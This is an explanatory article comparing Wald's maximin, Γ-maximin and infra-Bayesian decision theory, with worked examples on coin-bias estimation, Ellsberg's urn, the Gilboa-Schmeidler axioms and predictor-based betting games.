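# Infra-Bayesian decision theory, maximin and Γ-maximin: choosing against the worst environment

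## Choosing without known probabilities: the rules compared

Decision theory studies how an agent should pursue its aims when it does not know everything that affects the result. The standard rule requires probabilities. Wald's maximin, Γ-maximin (read "gamma-maximin") and infra-Bayesian decision theory are for agents that have no probabilities, or only inexact ones. Under all three, the agent rates each option by its worst case and picks the option whose worst case is least bad. A "case" is a single outcome in Wald's rule, a probability distribution in Γ-maximin, and a whole environment that responds to the agent's actions over time in infra-Bayesian theory. The statistician Abraham Wald developed his rule between 1939 and 1950. Statisticians and economists who worked with sets of probabilities later developed Γ-maximin. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the first account of infra-Bayesianism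 in 2020 as part of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

### States, acts and probabilities

A decision problem in its simplest form consists of states, acts and utilities. A state is one way the world might be, an act is something the chooser can do, and the utility u(a, s) is a number for how good the result is when act a meets state s. If the chooser also has a probability distribution P over the states, each act has an expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its utilities:

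E_P[u(a)] = Σ_s P(s) · u(a, s)

The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Its best-known defence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a short list of conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. But the probabilities in their lotteries are given, so this defence doesn't cover choices where the probabilities are unknown.

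Economists call that situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who separated it from ordinary risk in 1921. The chooser has no grounds to assign exact probabilities, whereas someone who puts rain at 50 per cent with little confidence still has a probability that the standard rule can use. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) write in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that an agent can average over ordinary probabilistic uncertainty, but that Knightian uncertainty is ambiguity it should not average away.

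A chooser in this position may still know, for instance, that the probability of state 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A credal set, written Γ, represents such knowledge as a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the chooser regards as possible. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its distributions, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. With two states, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the name, and Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*).

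Requiring the credal set to be closed and convex makes no difference to a chooser who cares only about worst cases. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, observes that any set of distributions and its closed convex hull give every act the same lower expectation, which is the act's smallest expected utility over the set. Expected utility is linear in the distribution P, so a mixture of two distributions gives an act a value between the values those two give it, and mixing never lowers the minimum.

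### Three rules and one table

With these terms the rules are short to state.

- Expected utility: choose the act a that maximises E_P[u(a)], for one distribution P.
- Wald's maximin: choose the act a that maximises min_s u(a, s), the worst outcome over all states.
- Γ-maximin: choose the act a that maximises min_{P∈Γ} E_P[u(a)], the lower expectation.

Three acts and two states are enough to make all three disagree. Let p be the probability of state 1.

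| Act | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Expected utility at p = 0.5 | Lower expectation for p in [0.3, 0.7] | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **5** | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | **3** |
| C | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | **3.5** | 2 |

The expected utilities of the acts are 10p for A, 3 + p for B and 2 + 5p for C. At p = 0.5, A has the highest. All three are lowest on the interval at p = 0.3, where they are 3, 3.3 and 3.5, so Γ-maximin picks C. Wald's rule does not use p. It compares the acts' worst payoffs, which are 0, 3 and 2, and picks B.

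Expected utility maximisation and Wald's maximin are the extreme cases of Γ-maximin (Troffaes 2007, *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*). If Γ contains a single distribution, the lower expectation is the ordinary expected utility. If Γ contains every distribution over the states, then for each act it includes the one that puts all the probability on that act's worst state. The lower expectation is then the utility of the act's worst outcome, because an average cannot fall below the smallest number in it. Wald's rule compares acts by this same value.

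The option Γ-maximin selects depends on how wide the chooser makes the interval around 0.5. If the interval extends no more than 0.1 to either side, Γ-maximin selects A, as expected utility does. Beyond 0.1 it selects C, and beyond 0.25 it selects B, up to the full interval from 0 to 1. If the true probability is 0.5, the more cautious options yield less on average than A: half a unit less for C and one and a half units less for B.

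In this table, Γ-maximin agrees with maximising expected utility under a pessimistic probability, such as p = 0.3, because every act does worse in state 2. The two rules can disagree when different acts have different worst cases. Troffaes gives an example with six options and a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Four of the options matter here: a bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, the reverse bet, a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a sure 2.35. Their lower expectations are 1.12, 1.2, 2.28 and 2.35, so Γ-maximin selects the sure amount. But the bet on tails has the highest expected utility if the probability of heads is below 0.4, the 3-or-2 bet does if it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and the bet on heads does if it is higher. The sure amount is therefore not E-admissible, meaning that it does not maximise expected utility for any distribution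 in the credal set.

Troffaes points out that a chooser could take the bet on tails with probability one fifth and the 3-or-2 bet with probability four fifths. This mixture gives 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the sure 2.35, so perhaps the sure amount should not be called optimal. A defender of Γ-maximin can accept this and keep the rule. If the mixture is added to the list of options, Γ-maximin picks it, since its lower expectation is 2.4 and nothing can do better (at p = 0.4 no option, and hence no mixture of options, is worth more than that). Kosoy states the general result that under a single distribution some unmixed option is always among the best, whereas over a credal set a randomised choice can be strictly better than every unmixed one. It is still disputed whether the chooser can really toss a coin without the rest of the world having access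 to the result.

Troffaes also objects that Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance, whereas other criteria keep several options and rule some out as beliefs become more precise. This objection matters less for an agent that has to act, since it must choose one option anyway. Troffaes grants that the rule suits someone who wants only the most pessimistic solution.

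Much of the literature states these rules in terms of losses, where smaller is better. Maximin then becomes minimax, and Γ-maximin becomes Γ-minimax, which chooses the option whose greatest expected loss over Γ is smallest. If the loss is 10 minus the utility, the worst losses of A, B and C are 10, 7 and 8, so minimax still chooses B. Their greatest expected losses over [0.3, 0.7] are 7, 6.7 and 6.5, so Γ-minimax still chooses C.

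### Agents that act more than once

An agent that acts repeatedly, observing something after each action, needs a policy, a complete plan that gives an action for every possible sequence of observations. The agent faces an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation based on past actions and observations. Together, the policy and environment determine the probability of every possible history of actions and observations, and therefore the policy's expected utility in that environment.

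A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it considers, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. The strongest results about such agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. If the prior gives that environment any positive probability, the agent's forecasts for the policy it follows become accurate over time.

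When an agent's prior excludes the true environment, its forecasts may still be tolerable, or they may be badly wrong. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an observer who believes that a sequence of heads and tails comes from independent tosses of one coin with an unknown bias, all biases being equally likely. The observer forecasts heads with probability (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). If the sequence in fact alternates strictly, the forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. If the sequence instead runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the forecasts are much worse. After the four heads, the observer has seen five heads in seven tosses and gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. After those, it gives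 tails a probability of about 65 per cent, just before sixteen heads. However much data it has, the observer ends every run with roughly two-to-one confidence in the side that will not appear in the next run.

Giving the observer a richer prior that includes doubling runs works for this sequence. The case for infra-Bayesianism is that richer priors cannot work in general for an agent in the real world, because the agent is smaller than what it has to model.

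### Why infra-Bayesianism uses sets

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), the first of the online posts in which Vanessa Kosoy and Appel (writing as Diffractor) introduced the theory, begins with that argument from size. A learning algorithm can only use hypotheses that it has the resources to compute. The world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents that are more complex still, so no hypothesis the agent can compute describes the world exactly. Other agents cause the same problem even in a small, fully specified game. Kosoy and Pathak imagine Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Bob adopts that strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false.

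Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy therefore set a weaker goal, since an agent that cannot learn the true environment may still learn some property of it. Kosoy gave a simple example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The world is an endless string of bits, and the hypothesis is that every second bit is 0. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions that make those bits 0 with certainty, whatever they imply about the others. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian could not average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, with definite forecasts for the bits the hypothesis was meant to leave open. Any forecast the agent can compute amounts to certainty that those bits are simple enough for it to compute, and they may not be.

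Once a hypothesis is a set of environments, a policy no longer has one expected utility, and the agent needs a rule for choosing among policies. The simplest infra-Bayesian rule is maximin again. For a set 𝓔 of environments, choose the policy π that maximises

min_{μ∈𝓔} E_{μ,π}[U]

where U is the utility of the whole history and the expectation is over the histories that π and μ produce together. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy". Murphy sees the policy and then chooses from the set. There need be no such opponent in the world. Kosoy describes the figure as a mathematical representation of aversion to the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities.

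The main defence of choosing by the worst case is that the minimum is a guarantee. If the true environment is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect at least that much, and more if nobody is working against it. An average over hypotheses gives no such guarantee. How much the guarantee is worth depends on the set, however. If utilities cannot fall below 0 and the set contains one environment in which every policy earns exactly 0, then every policy has a minimum of 0 and the rule cannot distinguish between them.

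Gelb illustrates the rule with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability one half. A predictor named Omega picks one of them to ask. The agent may bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline; a correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance on either question, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 a round, and he bets. But Omega can foresee his bets and ask a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and he averages 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round.

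Bob cannot fix this by choosing another distribution over the answers and Omega's pick that does not depend on his own bets. Under any such distribution, once Omega has asked a question, one of the two answers has a probability of at least one half, so betting on it looks profitable. To fix the problem, he would have to believe that the relation between Omega's pick and the true answers changes with how he bets, which Gelb regards as an odd causal structure to postulate. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, keeps the whole set of distributions that Bob might have held. For every way of betting, the set includes one in which Omega asks the wrong question for her, so the minimum is negative. Declining is worth 0 under all of them, so she declines.

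This result depends on Ingrid having no coin whose tosses Omega cannot foresee. If she had a fair one and bet according to its tosses, she would be right half the time on whichever question came up, and her guaranteed expectation would be 5 cents instead of nothing. This is the same gain from mixing as in Troffaes's example. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies and treat any randomising device as part of the environment, where it may be biased, broken or open to inspection. An agent with a trustworthy device can still use it through a hypothesis in which the device is sound.

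### What infra-Bayesianism adds to Γ-maximin

For a single choice with a fixed set of distributions over states, the infra-Bayesian rule and Γ-maximin are the same. Kosoy said in the AXRP interview that she took the sets from the existing theory of imprecise probability. She saw the main novelty in connecting them with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, and in generalising them for that purpose. Gelb's later series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the founding post now recommends reading instead, begins with plain credal sets and introduces the more general objects only near the end.

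Infra-Bayesian decision theory adds three things to Γ-maximin. First, its update rule keeps an agent from overturning its own best plan after an observation. To do this, the theory replaces each distribution with an a-measure, which is a distribution with a weight and a constant attached. Second, it lets the set of distributions depend on the agent's policy, so a hypothesis can describe a predictor who acts on a forecast of the agent's behavior. Third, it treats whole sets of distributions as rival hypotheses about an unknown environment, and bounds how much the agent loses while learning which to rely on.

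## Estimating a coin's bias: Wald's rule and Γ-minimax in statistics

Wald's maximin and Γ-maximin both began in statistics, where the chooser picks a method for drawing conclusions from data and counts losses instead of utilities. Wald outlined the theory in a 1939 paper, which assigned a loss to each wrong conclusion and compared methods by their expected loss. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) justifies judging a method by its worst case on the grounds that averaging over an unknown quantity requires a prior distribution, which in many problems doesn't exist or isn't known to the statistician. A small estimation problem shows what his rule recommends and the drawback of its caution.

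### The minimax estimator

A coin lands heads with unknown probability p. A statistician tosses it 100 times, counts X heads and announces an estimate of p. The loss is the squared error, (estimate − p)². An estimator d is a rule that gives an estimate d(X) for every possible count, and its risk at p is its expected loss when the coin's bias is p:

R(p, d) = E[(d(X) − p)²]

This is an average over the tosses, whose probabilities follow from p. Wald's rule takes the worst case over p alone. If it also took the worst case over the tosses, the data would be useless, because any count can occur under any p strictly between 0 and 1. The safest estimate would then be 0.5 whatever the count.

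The obvious estimator is the observed proportion, X/100. Its risk is p(1 − p)/100, which is 0.0025 at p = 0.5 and 0.0009 at p = 0.1. No estimator is best at every p, since always answering 0.3, whatever the data, has zero risk if p happens to be 0.3. Hoff (2013) points out in *Minimax estimation* that far too many estimators remain even after discarding any for which another has risk at least as low at every p and lower at some p. Those that remain include every weighted average of the observed proportion and a fixed guess.

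Wald's rule picks the estimator whose greatest risk is smallest. To find it, Hoff starts with estimators that treat the data as if the coin had already produced a extra heads and b extra tails:

d(X) = (X + a) / (100 + a + b)

R(p, d) = [100p(1 − p) + (a − (a + b)p)²] / (100 + a + b)²

The first term in the numerator comes from the randomness of the tosses, and the second from how far the imaginary tosses shift the estimate. When the numerator is expanded, the coefficient of p² is (a + b)² − 100 and the coefficient of p is 100 − 2a(a + b). Both are zero when a = b = 5. The estimator is then (X + 5)/110, and its risk is 25/110², or about 0.00207, for every p.

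No other estimator has a lower maximum risk. To see why, suppose p came from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, one of a standard family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. The estimator with the lowest average risk under that prior, called the Bayes rule for the prior, is (X + a)/(100 + a + b). For the beta(5, 5) prior, this is (X + 5)/110, which has an average risk of 0.00207, so no estimator has a lower average risk under that prior. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so every estimator has a risk of at least 0.00207 at some p. Since the risk of (X + 5)/110 never exceeds 0.00207, this estimator is minimax.

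The minimax estimator has lower risk than the plain proportion when p lies between about 0.292 and 0.708. The improvement is largest at p = 0.5, where its risk is 17 per cent lower. Outside that range its risk is higher, 2.3 times that of the proportion at p = 0.1 and about 21 times at p = 0.01. The advantage shrinks with more tosses. With 10,000, the minimax estimator does better only between about 0.43 and 0.57, and it lowers the greatest risk by 2 per cent.

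The result also depends on the loss. Hoff notes that dividing the squared error by p(1 − p), so that errors count for more when p is near 0 or 1, makes X/100 the minimax estimator.

### The game against Nature

In 1945 Wald connected his rule with John von Neumann's theory of games. Nature chooses p, the statistician chooses an estimator, and Nature gains what the statistician loses. If Nature chooses p at random, its strategy is a prior. A statistician who knows the prior can minimise expected loss by using the Bayes rule for it. The least favourable prior is the one for which this minimum is highest. For 100 tosses that prior is beta(5, 5).

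A least favourable prior has to keep p near 0.5, where the tosses vary most, and still leave it uncertain. If the prior put all its weight on p = 0.5, a statistician who knew that would answer 0.5 and lose nothing. Beta(5, 5) meets both requirements, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Other priors are equally unfavourable. Hoff observes that with n tosses the Bayes rule depends only on the prior's first n + 1 moments, the averages of p, p² and so on, so any prior that shares the first 101 moments of beta(5, 5) leads to the same estimator.

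In such a game it can matter who moves first. If the statistician commits to an estimator and Nature replies, the statistician loses

min over estimators of (max over priors of the expected loss).

If Nature commits to a prior and the statistician replies, the loss is

max over priors of (min over estimators of the expected loss).

The second quantity is never larger than the first, because whoever moves second can respond to the other's choice. The two are equal in the coin game, because a statistician who moves first with (X + 5)/110 loses 0.00207 under every prior, and one who moves second against beta(5, 5) loses at least 0.00207.

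Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees this equality whenever both players have finitely many options and may randomise. Here the equality depends on Nature randomising. If Nature had to announce a single value of p, the statistician would repeat it and lose nothing, but a statistician who moved first would still face a risk of 0.00207. The statistician doesn't need to randomise, because under squared error the average of two estimates never does worse than picking one of the two at random with equal probability.

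With infinitely many options the equality needs further conditions, and much of Wald's book is about finding them. He gives a game in which it fails. Two players each name a positive integer, and whoever names the larger one wins a unit from the other. If one player must reveal a strategy first, even a randomised one, the other can name a number so large that the first player's draw will almost never exceed it. Whichever player goes first therefore loses nearly a full unit on average.

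Wald points out that when the order in which the players choose makes no difference, neither gains by discovering the other's strategy. In that case, the cautious statistician chooses the same estimator as a Bayesian who believes the least favourable prior. In infra-Bayesian theory, Murphy always picks the environment after seeing the policy.

Wald wrote that one can hardly say Nature wants the statistician to lose, but that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did when its choice is unknown. He also used the game to prove a theorem that a statistician who rejects worst-case reasoning can still accept. Under general conditions, if a method is neither a Bayes rule for some prior nor a limiting case of one, then some method that is one or the other does at least as well at every p and better at some.

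### A set of priors instead of one or all

Suppose that each toss is an item from a production line and heads means a defect. Wald's book gives an early example of this kind, a batch of manufactured goods with an unknown proportion of defectives. The beta(5, 5) prior gives a defect rate below 0.1 a probability of about one in a thousand, so an inspector who uses (X + 5)/110 is guarding against a prior that hardly any inspector would believe. The prior also cannot be read as an opinion about the production line, because it changes with the sample size. For 10,000 items, the same derivation gives beta(50, 50).

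The statisticians Herbert Robbins, in 1951, and I. J. Good, in 1952, proposed a position between Wald's and the Bayesian one, which became Γ-minimax. Γ is the set of all priors that fit what the statistician knows. Work on particular families of priors followed in the 1970s. By the 1980s Γ-minimax was part of robust Bayesian statistics, which studies how much conclusions depend on the choice of prior. James Berger's textbook *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* (1985) covers it in that context. Brani Vidakovic's tutorial chapter *Γ-Minimax* (2000) gives the usual reason for using the rule, which is that people can seldom state a prior exactly. Utkin and Augustin's *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information and general ambiguity* (2005) treats "maxmin expected utility" and "MaxEMin" as other names for the rule.

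Say that the inspector's records of earlier lots show an average defect rate of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but are too thin to show the shape of the distribution. Let Γ contain every prior with that mean and that standard deviation. One of them is a beta distribution. Its mean a/(a + b) must be 0.1, and its variance, 0.1 × 0.9/(a + b + 1), must be 0.05² = 0.0025. This gives a + b = 35 and a = 3.5, so the Bayes rule for this prior is (X + 3.5)/135. Averaging the risk formula over any prior in Γ gives its expected loss:

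[100 · E[p(1 − p)] + 35² · Var(p)] / 135² = (8.75 + 3.0625) / 18,225 ≈ 0.00065

This sum depends only on the mean and variance of p, so it is the same for every prior in Γ. The earlier argument applies again. Under beta(3.5, 31.5), which belongs to Γ, no estimator has an expected loss below 0.00065, so every estimator's worst expected loss over Γ is at least that high. Since (X + 3.5)/135 achieves this bound, it is Γ-minimax, and beta(3.5, 31.5) is the least favourable prior in Γ.

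| Estimator | Risk at p = 0.05 | Risk at p = 0.1 | Risk at p = 0.2 | Risk at p = 0.5 | Expected loss, any prior in Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion, X/100 | 0.00048 | 0.00090 | 0.00160 | 0.00250 | 0.00088 |
| Minimax, (X + 5)/110 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 |
| Γ-minimax, (X + 3.5)/135 | 0.00043 | 0.00049 | 0.00155 | 0.01213 | 0.00065 |

Knowing the prior's mean and standard deviation has cut the guaranteed expected loss by more than two thirds, and the cautious estimator now also does better than the plain proportion. Its risk can be high at p = 0.5 because, under any prior with this mean and standard deviation, the probability of a defect rate of 0.5 or more is at most about 1.5 per cent.

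The Γ-minimax rule can still have a higher expected loss than the Bayes rule for the true prior. If the inspector knew that the defect rate was either 0.05 or 0.15, with equal chances, the prior would still belong to Γ, but its Bayes rule would have an expected loss of only about 0.0003. Knowing more moments of the prior narrows such gaps. With N tosses, a statistician needs N + 1 moments to work out the Bayes rule exactly. Joshi (1975), in *On the Minimax Estimation of a Random Probability with Known First N Moments*, proved Robbins's conjecture that when only the first N moments are known, the ratio of the Bayes rule's expected loss to the Γ-minimax rule's tends to 1 as N grows, whatever the prior.

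All of this assumes that the inspector chooses an estimator before seeing X. With a set of priors, choosing after the tosses instead can give a different estimate.

### How wide Γ should be

The objection to preparing for an implausible prior also applies to Γ-minimax if Γ contains one. The natural reply is that the chooser should remove it. In one of Hoff's examples, the rule is no help until someone does this. The task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution whose variance is also unknown. Because the variance can be arbitrarily large, every estimator has infinite maximum risk, so every estimator is trivially minimax. Once the statistician assumes any upper bound on the variance, however large, the sample average becomes minimax.

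An odd prior in Γ is often harmless, though. The inspector's Γ includes one that gives p = 0.5 a probability of about 1.5 per cent and otherwise sets p at about 0.094. Removing it would not change the choice of (X + 3.5)/135, as long as beta(3.5, 31.5) stays in the set. Hoff has a similar result for Wald's rule, in which the coin tosses are replaced by 100 independent measurements from any one distribution between 0 and 1, and X is their sum. Nature then has far more options, yet (X + 5)/110 is still the minimax estimate of the mean, with the same greatest risk. Coin tosses remain the worst case because, for a given mean, measurements vary most when each is either 0 or 1. An odd prior or distribution is therefore a concern only if including it makes the worst case worse.

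Narrowing Γ limits the guarantee to the priors left in the set. If a machine fails and the true defect rate jumps to 0.5, the inspector's estimator has a risk of 0.012, nearly six times that of the minimax estimator. Narrowing Γ is sound when the chooser has evidence against the excluded priors, but otherwise it replaces Knightian uncertainty with unjustified confidence.

Utkin and Augustin consider the pure worst-case rule too pessimistic. They keep the same set but score each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over that set. In their three-state example, an expert puts the average state number at no more than 2 and the probability of state 3 at no more than 0.3. One action yields utilities of 6, 3 and 1 in the three states, and the other yields 2, 7 and 4. Γ-maximin takes the first action with probability 5/8, which guarantees an expected utility of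 3.79 and has a highest expected utility of 4.5. With a weight of 0.6 on the lowest value, the probability rises to 8/9, the guarantee falls to 3.44 and the highest expected utility rises to 5.56. However, the weight measures the chooser's attitude, so evidence about the states cannot determine what it should be.

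## Ellsberg's urn: Γ-maximin against expected utility

The statisticians who developed Γ-minimax assumed that a careful person may have no exact prior. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a rational chooser always has one, at least implicitly. He proved that anyone whose preferences among acts meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution, even when no probabilities are given. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg replied with a few simple bets in which many reasonable people violate Savage's conditions and do not want to conform to them. Γ-maximin leads to the same choices these people make.

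### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the chooser doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball at random. The chooser first picks between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet that wins on black or yellow and a bet that wins on red or yellow. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) discuss this urn in a survey of research on ambiguity, economists' usual word for uncertainty about the odds themselves.

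Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. Let q be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | **1/3** |
| Black | q | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | **2/3** |
| Red or yellow | 1 − q | 1/3 |

Someone who maximises expected utility prefers red to black only if q is below 1/3, and prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow only if q is above 1/3, so no single distribution fits both preferences. Risk aversion cannot explain them either, because the bets all have the same two possible results, and even a very risk-averse person would prefer the bet more likely to win.

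Γ-maximin compares 1/3 with 0 in the first pair and 2/3 with 1/3 in the second, so it yields both preferences. It still yields them under partial ignorance about the 60 balls. If q lies between 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the comparisons are 1/3 with 0.3 and 2/3 with 0.6. Wald's maximin, applied to the colours, ranks all four bets equally because each can lose.

Most experiments with this urn have confirmed Ellsberg's prediction when people stand to win money. Some studies find that most people prefer the unknown odds when they stand to lose money.

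Savage's sure-thing principle fails here. If two acts have the same result in some event, the principle requires the preference between them to stay the same when that shared result changes. The bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow. Changing this shared loss to a win turns them into bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. Anyone who prefers red to black should therefore prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow.

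The argument for the principle is that the choice makes no difference if the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, both pairs reduce to red against black. The argument against it is that adding yellow to both bets changes which one has known odds. Black and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls, so the odds become known for the bet on black and unknown for the bet on red.

### The axioms behind Γ-maximin

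Anyone who gives up the sure-thing principle has to say which conditions on preference remain. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave conditions that lead exactly to Γ-maximin. Their acts assign a lottery with known odds to each state, so acts can be mixed. In every state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)h gives f's lottery with probability α and h's with probability 1 − α.

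In this setting, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle is independence, which requires that f be better than g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h is better than αg + (1 − α)h, for every third act h. Ellsberg's choosers violate this condition too. When the bets on red and on black are each mixed in equal parts with a bet on yellow, the lower expectations of the mixtures are 1/6 and 1/3 respectively. The mixture containing black is therefore better, although the bet on red alone was better than the bet on black alone.

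The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has six axioms:

1. Weak order: the chooser can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. Certainty-independence: the independence condition holds whenever h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state.
3. Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
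4. Monotonicity: if f's result is at least as good as g's in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. Non-degeneracy: the chooser prefers some act to some other.

Certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion replace full independence. A constant act cannot hedge against anything, so mixing two acts with it in the same proportion should not change which one is preferred. Mixing the bets on red and black in equal parts with a sure win raises their lower expectations from 1/3 and 0 to 2/3 and 1/2, and red is still preferred. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and are less likely to reverse their preference when the mixture is with a constant.

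Uncertainty aversion applies to mixtures that hedge. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but an equal mixture of the two wins with probability 1/3 however the 60 balls are divided between black and yellow. Someone who picks one of these two colours by tossing a fair coin therefore has the same chance of winning as someone who bets on red.

The theorem states that a preference satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions such that f is at least as good as g exactly when

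min_{P∈C} E_P[u(f)] ≥ min_{P∈C} E_P[u(g)].

The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. The set C is unique if the sixth axiom also holds.

The proof constructs u first, then C. Among constant acts, certainty-independence is the same as ordinary independence, so u follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Every other act gets the value of a constant act that the chooser finds equally good. By certainty-independence, adding a constant to an act's utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, does the same to its value. By uncertainty aversion, an equal mixture of two acts is worth at least the average of their values. A valuation with these properties is the minimum of a family of linear valuations, and by monotonicity each of these is an expectation under some probability distribution. C is the set of these distributions. If full independence held,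 one distribution would be enough, and the rule would be expected utility.

The set that the theorem recovers from someone's choices need not be what that person believes. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, points out that a chooser with a larger set, who also gives some weight to the best case, often makes the same choices. For bets on a single coin, the match can be exact. Suppose one person judges bets by their worst expectation, with a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7. Another knows nothing about the coin, so allows any probability of heads, and gives a weight of 0.7 to the worst expectation and 0.3 to the best. Both value a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.3, and they agree on every other bet on the coin. The axioms therefore support the form of the rule but don't determine which set an agent should start from. Infra-Bayesian theory starts with the set, as a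 hypothesis about the world, and derives the choices from it.

### A sure 0.4 and a fair coin

Γ-maximin can select an option that is not best under any distribution in the set, as it did with the sure 2.35 in Troffaes's example. In a simpler case, a coin lands heads with a probability p between 0.3 and 0.7. The chooser can take a sure 0.4 or bet on heads or tails, with a payoff of 1 for a correct bet. Each bet's expectation can be as low as 0.3, so Γ-maximin selects the sure 0.4. Yet for every p in the interval, one of the bets has an expectation of at least 0.5. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, uses the same three options, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.75, to compare rules for choosing with sets of probabilities.

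The chooser's difficulty is not knowing which bet is the good one, since the wrong one may be worth only 0.3. A second coin, known to be fair, solves the problem. If the chooser tosses it to decide between heads and tails, the expected payoff is

0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5

for every p. Γ-maximin now selects the toss. The toss is also E-admissible, because no option is worth more than 0.5 when p = 0.5. The same holds for any finite list of options once the chooser can mix them freely. By the minimax theorem, what Γ-maximin selects is then best under the least favourable distribution in the credal set. In a single choice, Γ-maximin therefore conflicts with E-admissibility only when some mixtures are unavailable.

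Nehring thinks that mixtures are almost always available, since people could even randomise in their heads. Infra-Bayesian theorists do not take this for granted, because they count the randomising device as part of the environment and its output as an observation. The agent's hypothesis then has to cover the device as well.

If the hypothesis allows any correlation between the device and the coin, Murphy can make the coin land opposite to the device every time. Each still comes up heads half the time, which fits the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, but the agent loses every bet. The toss then guarantees nothing, and the sure 0.4 is again the best option. If the device instead fails with probability at most ε, the toss guarantees 0.5 · (1 − ε), which is more than 0.4 if ε is below 0.2. The decision therefore depends on how far the agent can trust its device, which a model with built-in private randomness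 would obscure.

The toss also helps only if the chooser sticks to the result. Once the toss has picked heads, a bet on heads is again worth as little as 0.3, and a chooser who reconsidered would take the sure 0.4 instead.

### E-admissibility and maximality

Isaac Levi formulated E-admissibility and made it the first requirement on any choice. It excludes any option that is best under none of the distributions in the set, however safe that option is. Peter Walley appears to favour a weaker requirement called maximality, which excludes an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Both rules give different results from Γ-maximin in the coin problem.

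| Rule | Acceptable among heads, tails and the sure 0.4 | Acceptable when the fair toss is added |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | The sure 0.4 | The toss |
| E-admissibility | Heads, tails | Heads, tails, the toss |
| Maximality | All three | Heads, tails, the toss |

Without the toss, the sure 0.4 is maximal because neither bet beats it at every p. The toss beats it at every p, so when the toss is available, maximality and E-admissibility agree. As Schervish and colleagues recount, Walley proved that the two criteria always agree when the chooser can mix the options freely and the set of distributions is closed.

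All three rules withstand a standard argument for exact probabilities, that people without them will accept bets that add up to a certain loss. Suppose a person accepts a bet only when the rule allows betting and does not allow declining. Under each rule, every accepted bet then has a positive expected value for every distribution in the set. The sum of these bets does too, so it cannot lose in every state.

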